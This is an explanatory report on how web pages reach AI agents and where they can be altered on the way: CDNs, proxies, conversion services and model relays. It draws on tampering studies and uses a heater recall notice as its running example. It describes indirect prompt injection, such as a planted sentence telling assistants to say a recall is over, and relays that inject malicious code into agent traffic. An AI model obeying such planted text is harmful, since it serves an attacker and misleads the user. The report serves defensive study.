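# How AI agents can know that a web page is the one its author published

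## What does it mean for an agent to see the page its author published?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it do things such as open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and place orders. Much of what an agent does begins with reading a web page, which passes through many machines between its author and the model. Some of those machines store copies, some rewrite the page's code for speed, and the last ones usually strip it down to plain text. These steps are routine, but a machine that can read the page can also change it, and the model sees only the version that arrives.

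Suppose a manufacturer of electric heaters discovers that some of its heaters have faulty thermostats. An engineer writes a recall notice listing the affected lots, including lot 4471, and the company puts it on its website. A buyer finds a cheap second-hand heater from lot 4471 and asks an agent whether to buy it. The agent reads the notice, finds the lot number and advises the buyer not to buy the heater.

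Suppose the final 1 in lot number 4471 turns into a 7 somewhere between the engineer and the model. The agent then reads an ordinary recall notice that doesn't list lot 4471, and tells the buyer that the heater is fine. This is altered evidence, a change to the facts on the page. The agent is still carrying out the buyer's request, but it is relying on false facts. Now suppose every lot number arrives intact, but somebody has added a sentence telling AI assistants to assure buyers that the recall is over. This is a planted instruction, and an agent that follows it is carrying out somebody else's request instead of the buyer's.

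Security researchers call the planted sentence an indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves the instruction in data that the agent later retrieves for an innocent user, whereas in a direct injection the user types the malicious instruction into the chat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematising the idea. Greshake's *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) already included some elaborate cases, such as an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article that worked together with a second instruction retrieved by a search query.

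*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, in which content influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. In the paper's notation, the user sets a task G_u, the agent consults external content X_e, and the attacker controls some part M_a of that content. The definition does not depend on how M_a got into X_e. The website's owner may have put it there, a stranger may have posted it in a comment, or a machine that handled the page on its way to the agent may have inserted it.

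*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to how applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between them. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, two benchmarks that the survey cites, recorded attack success rates above 60 percent across leading models of their time. Altering evidence can mislead a model even without this weakness. A model that never followed third-party instructions would still accept 4477 as correct, and a filter that looks for commands would not detect a changed digit.

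### From the editor to the model

The engineer types the notice into the company's content management system, where colleagues and the system's administrators can read and edit it. When the engineer publishes the notice, the system sends the text to the origin server, the machine that runs the publisher's site, or to a database from which that server builds the page on request. So far the page has stayed with the company, though a hosting firm may own the hardware and have access to it.

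On many websites, visitors never reach that server. They reach a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers receive visitors on the site's behalf and send them stored or freshly fetched copies of its pages. The CDN normally holds these pages in readable form. The HTTP standard for web traffic, published by the RFC Editor, classes such a server as a gateway, which acts as the origin server towards the visitor and forwards requests to the real one behind it. Nottingham wrote in a message to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that, from the browser's view, the gateway is the origin server, even though CDN companies use the word "origin" for their customer's machine. The visitor's software cannot observe the machine behind the gateway. A standard on proxy errors in The RFC Archive notes that when that machine fails to answer, the intermediary often generates the response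 itself. An agent that requests the recall notice may therefore receive text that nobody at the manufacturer wrote.

The notice then passes through routers and internet providers, which carry only encrypted data if the address begins with https. Office networks can be an exception. An organisation may send its traffic through a proxy, a forwarding server that the client's own settings select. Some proxies transform the content they forward. If the proxy also decrypts traffic for inspection, the employer or its security supplier can read the notice too.

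Some agents use a full browser, which decrypts the page and builds the DOM, a tree of elements that scripts and browser extensions can then change. The agent reads the result as text derived from that tree, as the accessibility tree (an outline meant for screen readers and similar aids), or as a screenshot. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that these views discard the browser's record of where each element came from. A third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button both reach the model as text.

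Other agents never open a browser. When an agent uses Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's servers retrieve the page. The tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds on arrival, so a notice may arrive without lot numbers that a script adds. It also caches pages and may return an older version. Google's *URL context* looks in an internal index first and fetches the live page only if the address is missing there. According to Google Cloud's *URL context*, the index may be out of date. By default, AWS serves web search on Bedrock, its platform for AI models, entirely from its own index and cache, while OpenAI has its agents search the live internet and offers a cached mode as an option. When a page comes from an index or cache, the agent depends on a copy that the AI company retrieved from the manufacturer's site earlier.

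The harness makes the final changes to the page. It converts the page to text, may cut it off at a length limit, and in newer versions of Anthropic's tool can let the model write code that filters the text before it enters the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main model does not see the full text of most pages. It sends a question to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer. Anthropic warns that the answer can leave out anything the question did not cover. If the question is only whether the heater had a recall, the answer might be "yes" with no lot numbers.

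By this stage the AI company has held the page in readable form several times, and so has the harness's developer if that is a different firm. According to its documentation, the web fetch tool returns an address, the content and a retrieval time. The documentation lists no field for a certificate, a digest or a signature.

### What HTTPS covers

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing the 1 in 4471 to a 7 produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Two parties who compute the same digest can therefore be confident that they hold the same page. But an agent that compares a page against a digest it was sent also depends on where that digest came from, because an intermediary that rewrites the notice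 can send a new digest computed from the rewritten version.

A digital signature closes this gap. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the data, or often over a digest of the data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. An intermediary can recompute a digest but cannot produce the signature without the private key. The reader still has to know whose public key it is, so they rely on a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that the key belongs to a given domain, such as example.com. Browsers and other clients carry a list of authorities they trust and follow the chain of signatures back to one of them.

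TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, uses all of this to secure a connection. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the server should prove its identity, only the endpoints should be able to see the data, and attackers should not be able to modify it without detection. A connection opens with a handshake. In its usual form, the client and server exchange values from which both compute the same secret keys. The server sends its certificate and then signs the entire handshake with the matching private key, which shows that it hasn't just copied somebody else's certificate. Both sides then split their traffic into records and protect each one with the shared keys.

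The server signs the handshake but not the recall notice. The keys that protect the notice in transit are shared with the client, so the client could have produced the same records itself. An AI company that stored the notice last week can say that it came from example.com, but its ordinary TLS connection left it no proof to show anyone else.

The protection also covers only one connection, and a message may cross several. The RFC Editor text describes a chain with three intermediaries and four separate connections. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, 2024) explains that TLS therefore cannot guarantee integrity and authenticity from end to end if the site sits behind a gateway that decrypts traffic, or the client behind an inspection device. If the digit is altered inside the CDN, the CDN's server encrypts the wrong number. The agent's software then verifies the certificate, checks every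 record and correctly finds no error, because the change happened before the data entered that connection.

The CDN has not misrepresented itself either. Under the HTTP standard, a server is authoritative for an https address if it can use the private key of a certificate that the client trusts for that address. The origin must ensure that any service with control over the key handles the site responsibly. A successful check shows that the machine at the other end holds such a key, which normally means that the publisher has allowed it to answer. The check does not cover how that machine got the text.

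A browser that receives a bad certificate must either get the user's confirmation or end the connection. Automated clients, such as agents, must log the error if they have a suitable log and should end the connection, but the standard permits a setting that disables the check. If an agent's developer has used that setting, the agent lacks even the guarantee for the last connection.

### Author, publisher and truth

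A signature on the page itself would still be valid after the page passed through a CDN. *Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2020) proposed a format in which the signature covers the address, the response headers and, through a digest, the body. Such a signature represents the page's publisher rather than its author. The draft defines the publisher as the entity that controls the server for an origin (the scheme, host name and port that identify a site), and the author as the entity that wrote the content.

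Certificate authorities issue certificates to whoever controls a domain, and an engineer who writes a recall notice for a manufacturer has no key that a browser would recognise. This hardly matters for the notice on the manufacturer's own site. But a shop may copy the notice to its website with one number wrong and serve it under a valid certificate for the shop's domain. And if the manufacturer lets customers comment below the notice, it serves their comments under the same certificate as the notice itself.

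Integrity and authenticity are also different properties. An old network-management standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Security Services*, defines data integrity as the property that nobody has altered or destroyed data in an unauthorised manner, and data origin authentication as the property that the data's claimed origin has been corroborated. A forged notice can have perfect integrity, since every copy matches the forger's original. The word "unauthorised" is also open to interpretation. A CDN that rewrites a page's code for speed does so at the publisher's request, but if it garbles a lot number, the publisher has authorised the rewriting and not the error.

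A page can be intact and authentic but still be wrong. If the engineer mistyped the lot number in the notice, the buyer gets bad advice even from an exact, signed copy.

### Which version counts as the published one

HTTP does not guarantee a single original to compare against. In the standard's terms, an address identifies a resource, which can be almost anything, including "the current weather in Laguna Beach". The server sends a representation of that resource, and it may have several to choose from, depending on what the client asks for. Claude Code, for example, asks for Markdown, a plain-text format, in preference to HTML, so a site that supports this sends it a different file from the one it sends to a browser. Both files are the publisher's own, but their digests will not match.

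Personalisation creates more versions of the page, and nobody, not even the engineer, has seen them all. The manufacturer might show German visitors only the lots it sold in Germany, or list a logged-in customer's own heaters first.

Many pages are also unfinished when they leave the server, and the finished page exists only in the visitor's browser. Iqbal cites measurements in which third parties appear on 92 percent of pages, and the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. The site's operator does not control these parties and does not always know who they are. On the 1,270 pages that Iqbal tested, the browser's standard attribution credited 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site itself. Iqbal therefore defines input integrity as knowing who created or modified each piece of content that the agent reads. This can be known even for a page that has no original on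 the publisher's server.

The age of the copy also matters. In its first days, a recall notice may change every hour as the company traces more stock. If the company adds lot 4471 at ten o'clock, an agent that reads a nine o'clock copy at noon will mislead the buyer, even though the copy is intact and authentic. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* acknowledges that results from saved pages may lack the exact time of saving, and advises against relying on them as audit-grade evidence of a page at a specific moment.

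"The page its author published" must therefore mean the author's content in a version that the publisher chose to send to this kind of visitor, in this format, at a stated time. A buyer who asks about lot 4471 at noon needs the noon version, and the agent can't tell whether an undated copy is that version.

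## How often have networks and proxies altered pages in transit?

For much of the web's history, most pages crossed the internet unencrypted, so any machine that carried a page could rewrite it. According to Google (2025), 30 to 45 percent of page loads in its Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015, and 95 to 99 percent did by about 2020. Most measurements of altered pages come from before this shift or from pages still sent unencrypted. Their rates no longer describe ordinary browsing, but they show who changed pages when it was easy, and why.

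### Changes on an unencrypted web

*Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires* (Reis, Gribble and colleagues, 2008) describes a test page that went online in July 2007 with a "web tripwire" in it. This JavaScript ran in the visitor's browser, compared the HTML that arrived with the HTML the server had sent, and reported any difference. Stories on the news sites Slashdot and Digg helped bring visitors from 50,171 internet addresses within 20 days. At 657 of those addresses, or 1.3 percent, the page had changed on the way.

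The visitors' own software made about 70 percent of the changes. Popup blockers changed the page at 277 addresses and ad blockers at 188, usually by running as small proxies on the visitor's computer and inserting script into every page. Internet providers seemed to have changed the page on purpose at 46 addresses, either to add advertisements or to shrink it for slow connections, and malware changed it at three.

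Much of the harm was accidental. One personal firewall inserted its popup-blocking code even into comment boxes, so the code appeared in published comments on MySpace and more than 20 forums. Filtering products at 125 addresses left the page vulnerable to outsiders running scripts on it. Some company caches removed the tags that told them not to store the page, which could leave users with an old copy.

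The 1.3 percent is a lower bound for these visitors, since a program could leave the test page alone or strip out the tripwire. The visitors were technically minded and may run more filtering software than most people. The page consisted partly of random text, so nobody had a reason to change a particular fact on it, and the study was unlikely to catch someone who alters details such as lot numbers.

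A single test page also misses operators who interfere only with certain websites. For *Website-Targeted False Content Injection by Network Operators*, Nakibly, Schcolnik and Rubin (2016) instead monitored real traffic at the network borders of four institutions (three universities and a technology company). Their data covered more than 75,000 users and 129 million unencrypted sessions with over 1.5 million server addresses.

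The researchers looked for requests that received two different replies, one real and one forged. Computers number the bytes they send over a connection so that the receiver can put them in order. If two packets arrive with the same numbers, the receiver keeps the first and discards the second as a duplicate. An operator that sees a request can therefore send a forged reply, and the user gets whichever reply arrives first. The real reply still arrives, so an observer at the border sees both. The real reply came first in only 32 percent of the cases the researchers recorded.

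One study found about 400 injections that changed web content and sorted them into 14 groups by what the operator had injected. Seven groups served advertisements, and five showed strong signs of malicious intent. In one of those five, visitors to gpwa.org received a script that sent them to qpwa.org, an address that differs by one letter.

Four hundred cases in 129 million sessions is very few. However, the institutions were in a Western country, and only about 2 percent of the monitored web traffic went to China, where most of the affected servers were. When Nakibly and colleagues could estimate where a forged packet came from, they traced it to the network that hosted the website. The suspected operators included China Unicom and China Telecom. An operator in that position can alter the site's pages for every visitor, including an AI company's data centre, whereas a popup blocker alters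 pages only for the person who installed it.

Each group of injections usually lasted one to three days, and the researchers could not reproduce any of them afterwards, so a person who rechecks a suspicious page a week later may find nothing wrong. The method also cannot detect a change if an operator rewrites the real packet instead of racing it with a forged one, because only one packet arrives and there is nothing to compare it with.

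### Proxies that anyone can use

An open proxy forwards traffic for anyone who enters its address in their settings. People use such proxies to get around regional blocks or hide their own address, often without knowing who runs them. In three large studies, researchers requested known pages through thousands of these proxies and compared what came back with the originals.

Tsirantonakis, Ilia and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Analysis of Content Modification by Open HTTP Proxies* (2018), collected 65,871 listed proxies in the spring of 2017, of which 19,473 successfully fetched a test page. About 38 percent of the working proxies changed the page, and 5.15 percent did so in ways the researchers classed as malicious or unwanted. Within that smaller group, 47 percent injected advertisements, 39 percent injected code that collected user information for tracking, and 12 percent tried to redirect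 the user to pages with malware. Proxies that appeared only on a paid subscription service were malicious slightly more often (6.16 percent) than those that appeared only on free lists (5.82 percent).

Mani, Vaidya and colleagues (2018), in *An Extensive Evaluation of the Internet's Open Proxies*, tested about 107,000 listed proxies, more than 92 percent of which never responded usefully. Requests for a web page returned unexpected content 10.5 percent of the time. The researchers manually checked the 169 unexpected pages from one day and judged 16.6 percent of them malicious, or 2.2 percent of that day's requests. Most of the rest were error messages. In a few cases the proxy had only reordered the attributes inside a tag. Such a page would look the same to a reader but fail a digest comparison.

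*Shining a light on dark places* (Bian, Hao and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the three studies, ran from September 2019 to June 2020. It found that 7.17 percent of responsive proxies changed the page, and 76.42 percent of those did so maliciously, mostly through redirects and injected advertisements.

| Study | Proxies tested | Changed the page | Changed it maliciously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirantonakis and colleagues | 19,473 | 38.21% of proxies | 5.15% of proxies |
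| Mani and colleagues | 1,259 on the day examined by hand | 10.5% of requests over four weeks | 2.2% of requests on that day |
| Bian and colleagues | 104,114 | 7.17% of proxies | about 5.5% of proxies |

The drop from 38 to 7 percent in three years probably owes more to differences in the test pages than to better behavior by proxies. One of the two decoy sites in the 2017 test carried three fake advertisements, and the most common change was a "privacy-protecting" proxy removing advertisements and trackers. The 2019 test used static pages, and its list of harmless changes does not mention ad removal. That list consists mainly of refusals for lack of permission and machines that were never open proxies. Mani's figure is a share of requests rather than of proxies, and it includes login and error pages that arrived with a success code.

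The shares of malicious proxies are much closer together. In both studies that counted proxies, about one working proxy in twenty tampered with pages for gain or to attack the user. These proxies are hard to identify in advance. Tsirantonakis's team published a service that reports misbehaving proxies, but it listed none of the 469 proxies that Mani and colleagues found returning malicious files.

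Someone other than the proxy's operator sometimes alters the page. Mani's team could not distinguish changes made at the proxy from changes made between the proxy and the website. Bian and colleagues found 2,107 proxies, all in Indonesia, that returned similar injected code for advertising or data collection, and they attributed the injections to Indonesian internet providers. They also cite work by Chung and colleagues, who sent traffic through a paid service that uses home connections and found some kind of interference at up to 4.8 percent of those connections. By contrast, Mani's team fetched files for nearly a month through every available exit relay of Tor, an anonymity network, and found no altered content.

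### What encryption ended, and what it left

HTTPS stopped forged packets of this kind because the forger lacks the connection's keys. A network, or a proxy that only passes on encrypted data, can still block or delay the recall notice but cannot change a lot number in it. In the 2018 tests, 70 percent of the proxies that had returned correct pages also let HTTPS traffic through. Of 9,625 proxies that supported HTTPS, 102 (1.06 percent) replaced the site's certificate. An agent that doesn't check certificates would accept the substitute.

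Very little public browsing is still unencrypted. Excluding private networks, Google put the share of Chrome page loads over HTTPS at nearly 97 percent on Linux, 98 percent on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before it makes an insecure connection. Many of the remaining insecure connections are easy to overlook because an old http address redirects immediately to an https one. An attacker on the network can hijack that first request and send the visitor elsewhere. Chrome's warning protects people using the browser, but it doesn't appear when a program fetches pages with its own HTTP library, so the developer has to decide whether the program should refuse http addresses.

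A larger gap remains where a device's owner allows software to decrypt HTTPS, as some office proxies and antivirus programs do. The administrator or the installer adds an extra certificate authority to the list that the device trusts. When the browser connects to example.com, the software answers in the site's place with a new certificate for example.com, signed by the added authority. The browser accepts the certificate because the device trusts that authority. The software keeps a second connection to the real site and reads the page as it passes through.

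Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, showed how a website can detect interception. Every browser opens a TLS connection with a characteristic list of options. If a visitor claims to use Chrome but offers options that Chrome never offers, some other program has probably opened the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections and found interception in 4.0 percent of Firefox's update checks, 6.2 percent of connections to a set of online shops, and 10.9 percent of American connections to Cloudflare, a CDN company. Firefox's rate was probably the lowest because it keeps its own list of trusted authorities, which some antivirus programs don't change. Of the interceptions at the shops that the researchers could attribute, antivirus software accounted for 58 percent, company proxies for 35 percent and malware for about 1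 percent.

These numbers date from 2015 and 2016, and newer ones of similar breadth are hard to find, but the practice has continued. *Common pitfalls of breaking up HTTPS connections* (2022) discusses antivirus programs that act as local HTTPS proxies, and warns their makers never to ship the same private key with every copy. Anyone who extracted that key from one copy could impersonate websites to all the other customers.

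Durumeric's team counted how often products decrypted traffic, not how often they altered it, and most of these products decrypt pages to look for malware or block forbidden sites. But they can let others alter pages. Of twelve company products the team tested, eleven exposed connections to known attacks in their default settings, and five had severe flaws, such as failing to validate certificates properly. If the buyer's agent read the recall notice through one of those five, an impostor between the proxy and the manufacturer could supply a notice with the wrong lot number. The proxy would accept it, encrypt it again and pass it on under a certificate that the buyer's device trusts, so the agent's own check would succeed.

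The interception figures cannot be assumed to apply to agents. The raw rate at Cloudflare was 31 percent, which the researchers attributed largely to automated programs posing as browsers. They filtered out as many of these programs as they could, along with networks belonging to cloud and hosting companies. This would have removed much of the traffic that most resembled an agent's.

### Home connections, and what is known about agents

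Users choose to use an open proxy, but a transparent proxy intercepts their traffic without any setting on their device. Internet providers and companies run transparent proxies, and some home routers act as one. Bian, Jin and colleagues, in *Silent Observers Make a Difference* (2024), looked for transparent proxies from 951,877 home internet addresses between September 2021 and June 2022. They reached these addresses through ProxyRack, a residential proxy service that routes its customers' traffic through the connections of people who have agreed to share them.

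From each home, the researchers sent a request to their own server but named a different website in it. At 32,246 addresses, or 3.4 percent, a proxy looked up the named website and sent the request there instead. More dangerously, at 11,286 addresses, or 1.2 percent, a proxy fetched the researchers' harmless file and stored it as though it had come from the named website. Anyone behind the same proxy who then requested that file from the real website could receive the researchers' version. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

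Thailand accounted for 95 percent of the second group, so the 1.2 percent figure is not a worldwide rate. Bian and colleagues counted connections on which somebody could have replaced a page, not pages that had been replaced. All their requests were unencrypted, whereas a recall notice at an https address would have been safe from both kinds of proxy.

None of these studies measured alteration of AI agents' own traffic or established whether AI companies send their page fetchers through proxy services. Any estimate for agents has to start from the route the page takes. When an AI company's servers fetch the notice, it does not pass through the buyer's antivirus program or office proxy, the kind of software that made most of the changes in 2007. An agent that works in a browser on an office laptop receives the page after those products have handled it. If a developer rents residential proxies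 to make an agent look like an ordinary visitor, the page travels through a stranger's home connection, where encryption and a working certificate check are the main protection.

The effect of an alteration also depends on how the agent processes the page. Much of what operators and proxies injected was script, so a fetcher that keeps only the text and runs no scripts would lose most of the injected advertisements. It would still pass on a page that a proxy had replaced completely. An agent with a full browser would run the scripts and could then read whatever they added. Nobody in these studies searched for instructions aimed at a model, and nearly all the data predate the common use of agents, but a party that can insert an advertisement into a page can also insert such instructions.

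## What do CDNs, edge scripts and conversion services change?

Encryption stops an internet provider from rewriting the recall notice, but it doesn't stop a CDN, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the CDN's server. This is called TLS termination. The manufacturer points its domain name at the CDN and lets the CDN use a certificate for that domain. When an agent asks for the notice, a CDN server completes the handshake with the certificate's private key and decrypts the request. If the server has a stored copy of the notice, it sends that. Otherwise it opens a second connection to the manufacturer's origin server, fetches the notice, decrypts it and encrypts it again for the agent.

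The CDN's software can change the notice between those two connections without affecting the agent's TLS check. The agent also learns nothing about the second connection. *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF's HTTP standard, says a gateway such as a CDN may use any protocol to fetch pages from the server behind it. The notice could therefore cross the internet unencrypted from the manufacturer to the CDN, exposed to the kind of forgery Nakibly and colleagues recorded, and still reach the agent from an https address.

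### Ordinary rewrites

Much of what a CDN does to a page doesn't change the facts on it. It may compress the page with a method such as gzip, which the agent's software reverses to recover exactly the same bytes. It may also strip spaces and comments from the code, shrink images, or insert a script that measures loading times.

A bot challenge is more disruptive. If the CDN flags a visitor as a possible program, it can hold back the page and send a short test that runs in a browser. An agent without a browser can't complete the test, so it receives a request to enable JavaScript instead of the notice. A well-built harness reports this as a failure. If the harness instead passes the text to the model as the content of the manufacturer's page, the model finds no mention of lot 4471.

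Publishers can also run their own programs, called edge scripts, on the CDN's servers. An edge script can add, remove or replace any part of a page before it reaches the visitor, for example to show prices in the visitor's currency. Anyone who can edit the script, including an employee, a contractor or somebody with a stolen password, can also change the recall notice. The engineer who then checks the content management system will still find the correct lot number.

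An edge script can damage a page even when its author means no harm. A tutorial on techfordev shows how to build one that converts pages to Markdown with a few simple rules, because the usual conversion libraries exceed the limits of the CDN's free plan. One rule deletes every "figure" element. HTML allows a table inside a figure, so if the manufacturer's web designer had put the table of lots in one to give it a caption, the script would delete the table and leave a neatly formatted recall notice that lists no lots.

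### Markdown for Agents

Cloudflare began offering this kind of conversion as a standard feature in February 2026. Publishers on its paid plans can turn it on for all or part of a site. Cloudflare powers roughly 20 percent of the web, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert*.

Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents*, in its October 2026 version, describes how Cloudflare converts web pages to Markdown. If a client lists text/markdown in its request's Accept header, which names the formats it would like, and the publisher has enabled the feature, Cloudflare fetches the ordinary HTML page from the origin server, converts it and sends the result. The conversion removes page headers, footers, navigation menus, scripts and style rules. It copies the title, the description and the address of a preview image from the page's metadata into a block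 at the top. At the end it adds any JSON-LD, a structured-data format in which sites describe their pages to search engines.

When Cloudflare converts a page, it keeps most of the origin server's response headers but drops those that no longer match the new body. These include the ETag, which identifies a particular version of a page, and Last-Modified, the date of the last change. Clients normally send these values back to check whether a page has changed since they last fetched it, but Cloudflare can't do this check for a converted page. A digest of the original HTML wouldn't match the converted page either.

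Cloudflare may also add a header called Content-Signal, which states how others may use the page. In February, the header on every converted response permitted AI training, search and use as input to AI systems. By October, Cloudflare was preserving the publisher's own signal and adding the permissive one only if the publisher had set none. A manufacturer that never considered whether to allow these uses would still appear to have agreed to all three.

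### The recall notice after conversion

The sentence that lists lot 4471 is in the main text of the notice, so it should survive conversion. Cloudflare's *How it works* lists header and footer elements among those the conversion removes. If the company adds lots at ten o'clock and puts a banner in the page header telling visitors to check the list again, the conversion removes the banner. If the footer contains the revision date and a telephone number for doubtful cases, it removes those too. HTML also allows a header element inside an article, often for the title and date, so a converter that removed every header element would also remove the notice's own date.

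The converter deletes scripts without running them, so lots that a script loads after the page opens are also missing, as they are with Anthropic's fetch tool. The agent receives the text introducing a table but not the table itself.

Conversion can also make old text more prominent. On the first day of the recall, the manufacturer may have written a metadata description that reads "Recall of heaters from lots 4460 to 4470". Visitors never see this line on the page, so nobody remembers to update it when the company adds lot 4471. The Markdown version puts it above the notice, and the JSON-LD at the end may repeat it. The model then receives an outdated summary that conflicts with the correct list, even though both came from the manufacturer.

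Without Last-Modified, it is harder to tell whether the agent has the noon version or the nine o'clock one. Cloudflare does preserve the Age header, which shows how long ago a stored copy was last checked against the origin server. A harness could use Age to reject a copy last checked three hours ago, but not to find out when the page was last edited.

Conversion can also leave in text that it should remove. Document360, which sells documentation software, reports in *How Cloudflare Serves Markdown to AI Agents Explained* that the converted text still included parts of the interface, such as a search button and a read-aloud control. Stray buttons are unlikely to mislead the buyer, but they suggest that general rules for separating content from clutter fit some sites badly. A rule that keeps a button on one site may remove a safety warning on another.

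The agent is unlikely to notice any of this. The example response in Cloudflare's documentation has the ordinary success code, 200, and no header that identifies who converted the page. It looks like a Markdown file that the publisher wrote.

### Arguments over conversion

The main argument for converting pages to Markdown is that it saves money. Models read text in units called tokens, and developers usually pay by the token. Cloudflare counted 16,180 tokens in the HTML version of the announcement of its conversion service and 3,150 in the Markdown version, a reduction of about 80 percent. Much of the difference is layout code that means nothing to the reader. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode were already requesting Markdown from sites before the launch.

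Conversion by the CDN also has an advantage for integrity, because the publisher can check the result. Most harnesses already convert HTML to text, each in its own way, and the publisher never sees the output. If Cloudflare converts the notice, the manufacturer can request the Markdown version and check that lot 4471 is still there. The manufacturer can also enable conversion for manuals but not for recall notices.

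Some of the strongest objections have come from people who work on search engines. Shortly before the launch, John Mueller of Google asked of language models, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" Search Engine Journal points out that Mueller was criticising sites that detect AI crawlers and send them separately built pages, whereas Cloudflare converts the same page when a client asks for another format. But Mueller took the same position in a Reddit discussion of Cloudflare's feature, asking why anyone would add a parallel version for bots instead of improving the site for everyone.

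Fabrice Canel of Microsoft, whom Search Engine Land also quotes, objected that site owners often neglect versions that users don't see, and that human readers help get faults fixed. Automatic conversion avoids part of this problem because it starts from the live page and can't fall months behind it. But Canel's point about human readers still holds, because if the converter drops the table of lots, visitors to the website still see the complete notice and nobody complains.

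Jono Alderson, a search consultant, argued that a machine-only page creates "a second candidate version of reality". An AI company has to trust that page, ignore it or check it against the HTML. The check would catch a missing table, but, as Mueller remarked, a company that fetches the HTML for every page has little reason to want the Markdown. Another consultant, David McSweeney, showed that Cloudflare forwards the request for Markdown to the origin server, which makes it easier for a dishonest site to identify agents and deceive them.

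### Decoy pages for unwanted crawlers

Cloudflare also has a feature that shows some automated visitors pages unrelated to the site. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) presents it as a defence against crawlers that collect training data from sites whose owners have asked them not to. At the time, AI crawlers were sending Cloudflare's network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1 percent of the total. Blocking them alerted their operators, who then changed their methods.

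AI Labyrinth lets the crawler continue and wastes its time. Cloudflare uses an open-source language model to write pages on many topics in advance. When it detects unwanted crawling on a site that has opted in, it hides links to these pages in the site's real pages. Cloudflare treats any visitor that goes four links deep into the generated pages as a bot, because it assumes no human would do so, and uses the visit to improve its detection. Cloudflare still offers the feature. Its *AI Labyrinth*, dated August 2026, describes invisible links with "nofollow" tags, a standard way to ask crawlers not to follow a link.

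The decoy pages are unlikely to contain a false lot number because Cloudflare, to avoid spreading misinformation, based them on real scientific facts unrelated to the site. It shows the hidden links to these pages only to suspected scrapers and lets verified crawlers browse normally. The risk for the buyer is that Cloudflare mistakes the agent for a scraper, and the announcement gives no figure for how often this happens. The mistake would matter very little to an agent that reads only the recall notice, but one that searches the whole site for lot 4471 could follow the hidden links, waste time on unrelated science and attribute it to the manufacturer.

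The page with the inserted links still arrives under the manufacturer's valid certificate. The manufacturer chose to have such pages sent to a certain kind of visitor, but no author at the company wrote or saw them.

### Services that the publisher did not choose

A developer whose agent needs Markdown from a site that doesn't offer it can send the address or the file to a conversion service. Cloudflare runs two that accept material from any source. AI.toMarkdown converts many kinds of document, and Browser Run opens a page in a real browser before converting it, so a table loaded by a script may appear. The publisher isn't involved and may not know. The agent's TLS check covers only its connection to the service, so the agent depends on the service's copy, as it does with the indexes and caches that AI companies run.

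These services can introduce errors without any attacker. Cloudflare's converter uses a PDF's heading and table tags if it has them, but otherwise extracts the text of each page as it stands. A table of lots and production dates could then become a run of numbers with no clear link between them. For an image file, one model detects objects and another writes a description. If the manufacturer publishes a photograph of the label on a faulty heater, the agent receives that description, which might omit the lot number or change 4471 to 4477.

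The text may pass through another company after the harness has fetched it. Many developers reach AI models through a relay, also called a router, which offers models from several companies at a single address and often at a lower price. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a router holds the whole exchange in readable form, including the input and output of every tool. A fetched web page is tool output, so the recall notice could reach the harness intact and the router could still change it before it reaches the model.

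In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that nine, about 2 percent, injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers that helped them evade detection, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The researchers also found that no AI company enforced a cryptographic integrity check between the developer's software and the model.

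In a smaller study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues sent harmless requests about code and software setup to 20 relays and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible. If 2 percent of all relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The study's sample also wasn't random, and it left out services that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface. The requests were short and self-contained, so they may not have triggered attacks that depend on credentials or longer tasks.

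Wu's team did find other irregularities. Four relays returned requests to use tools even though the researchers had explicitly disabled tools, but this did not happen again when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the AI company's own service did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays had only counted differently or had added text to the requests, in which case the model would have read thousands of tokens that the developer never wrote. The team examined what the relays sent back, so its tests could not have caught a relay that changed a web page on the way to the model.

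Some researchers propose running the relay's forwarding code in an enclave, a protected environment that the developer's software can verify before sending anything. Wu and colleagues describe one such system, AEGIS. It would protect the notice from the relay's operator, but it couldn't correct a lot number that had changed earlier.

### What no-transform does and does not bind

Publishers have one direct way in HTTP to refuse changes of this kind. A server can add the "no-transform" directive to a response's Cache-Control header, and the IETF's *HTTP Caching* then forbids all intermediaries from transforming the content, whether or not they store copies. A client can also include the directive in its request, but intermediaries are not required to follow it there.

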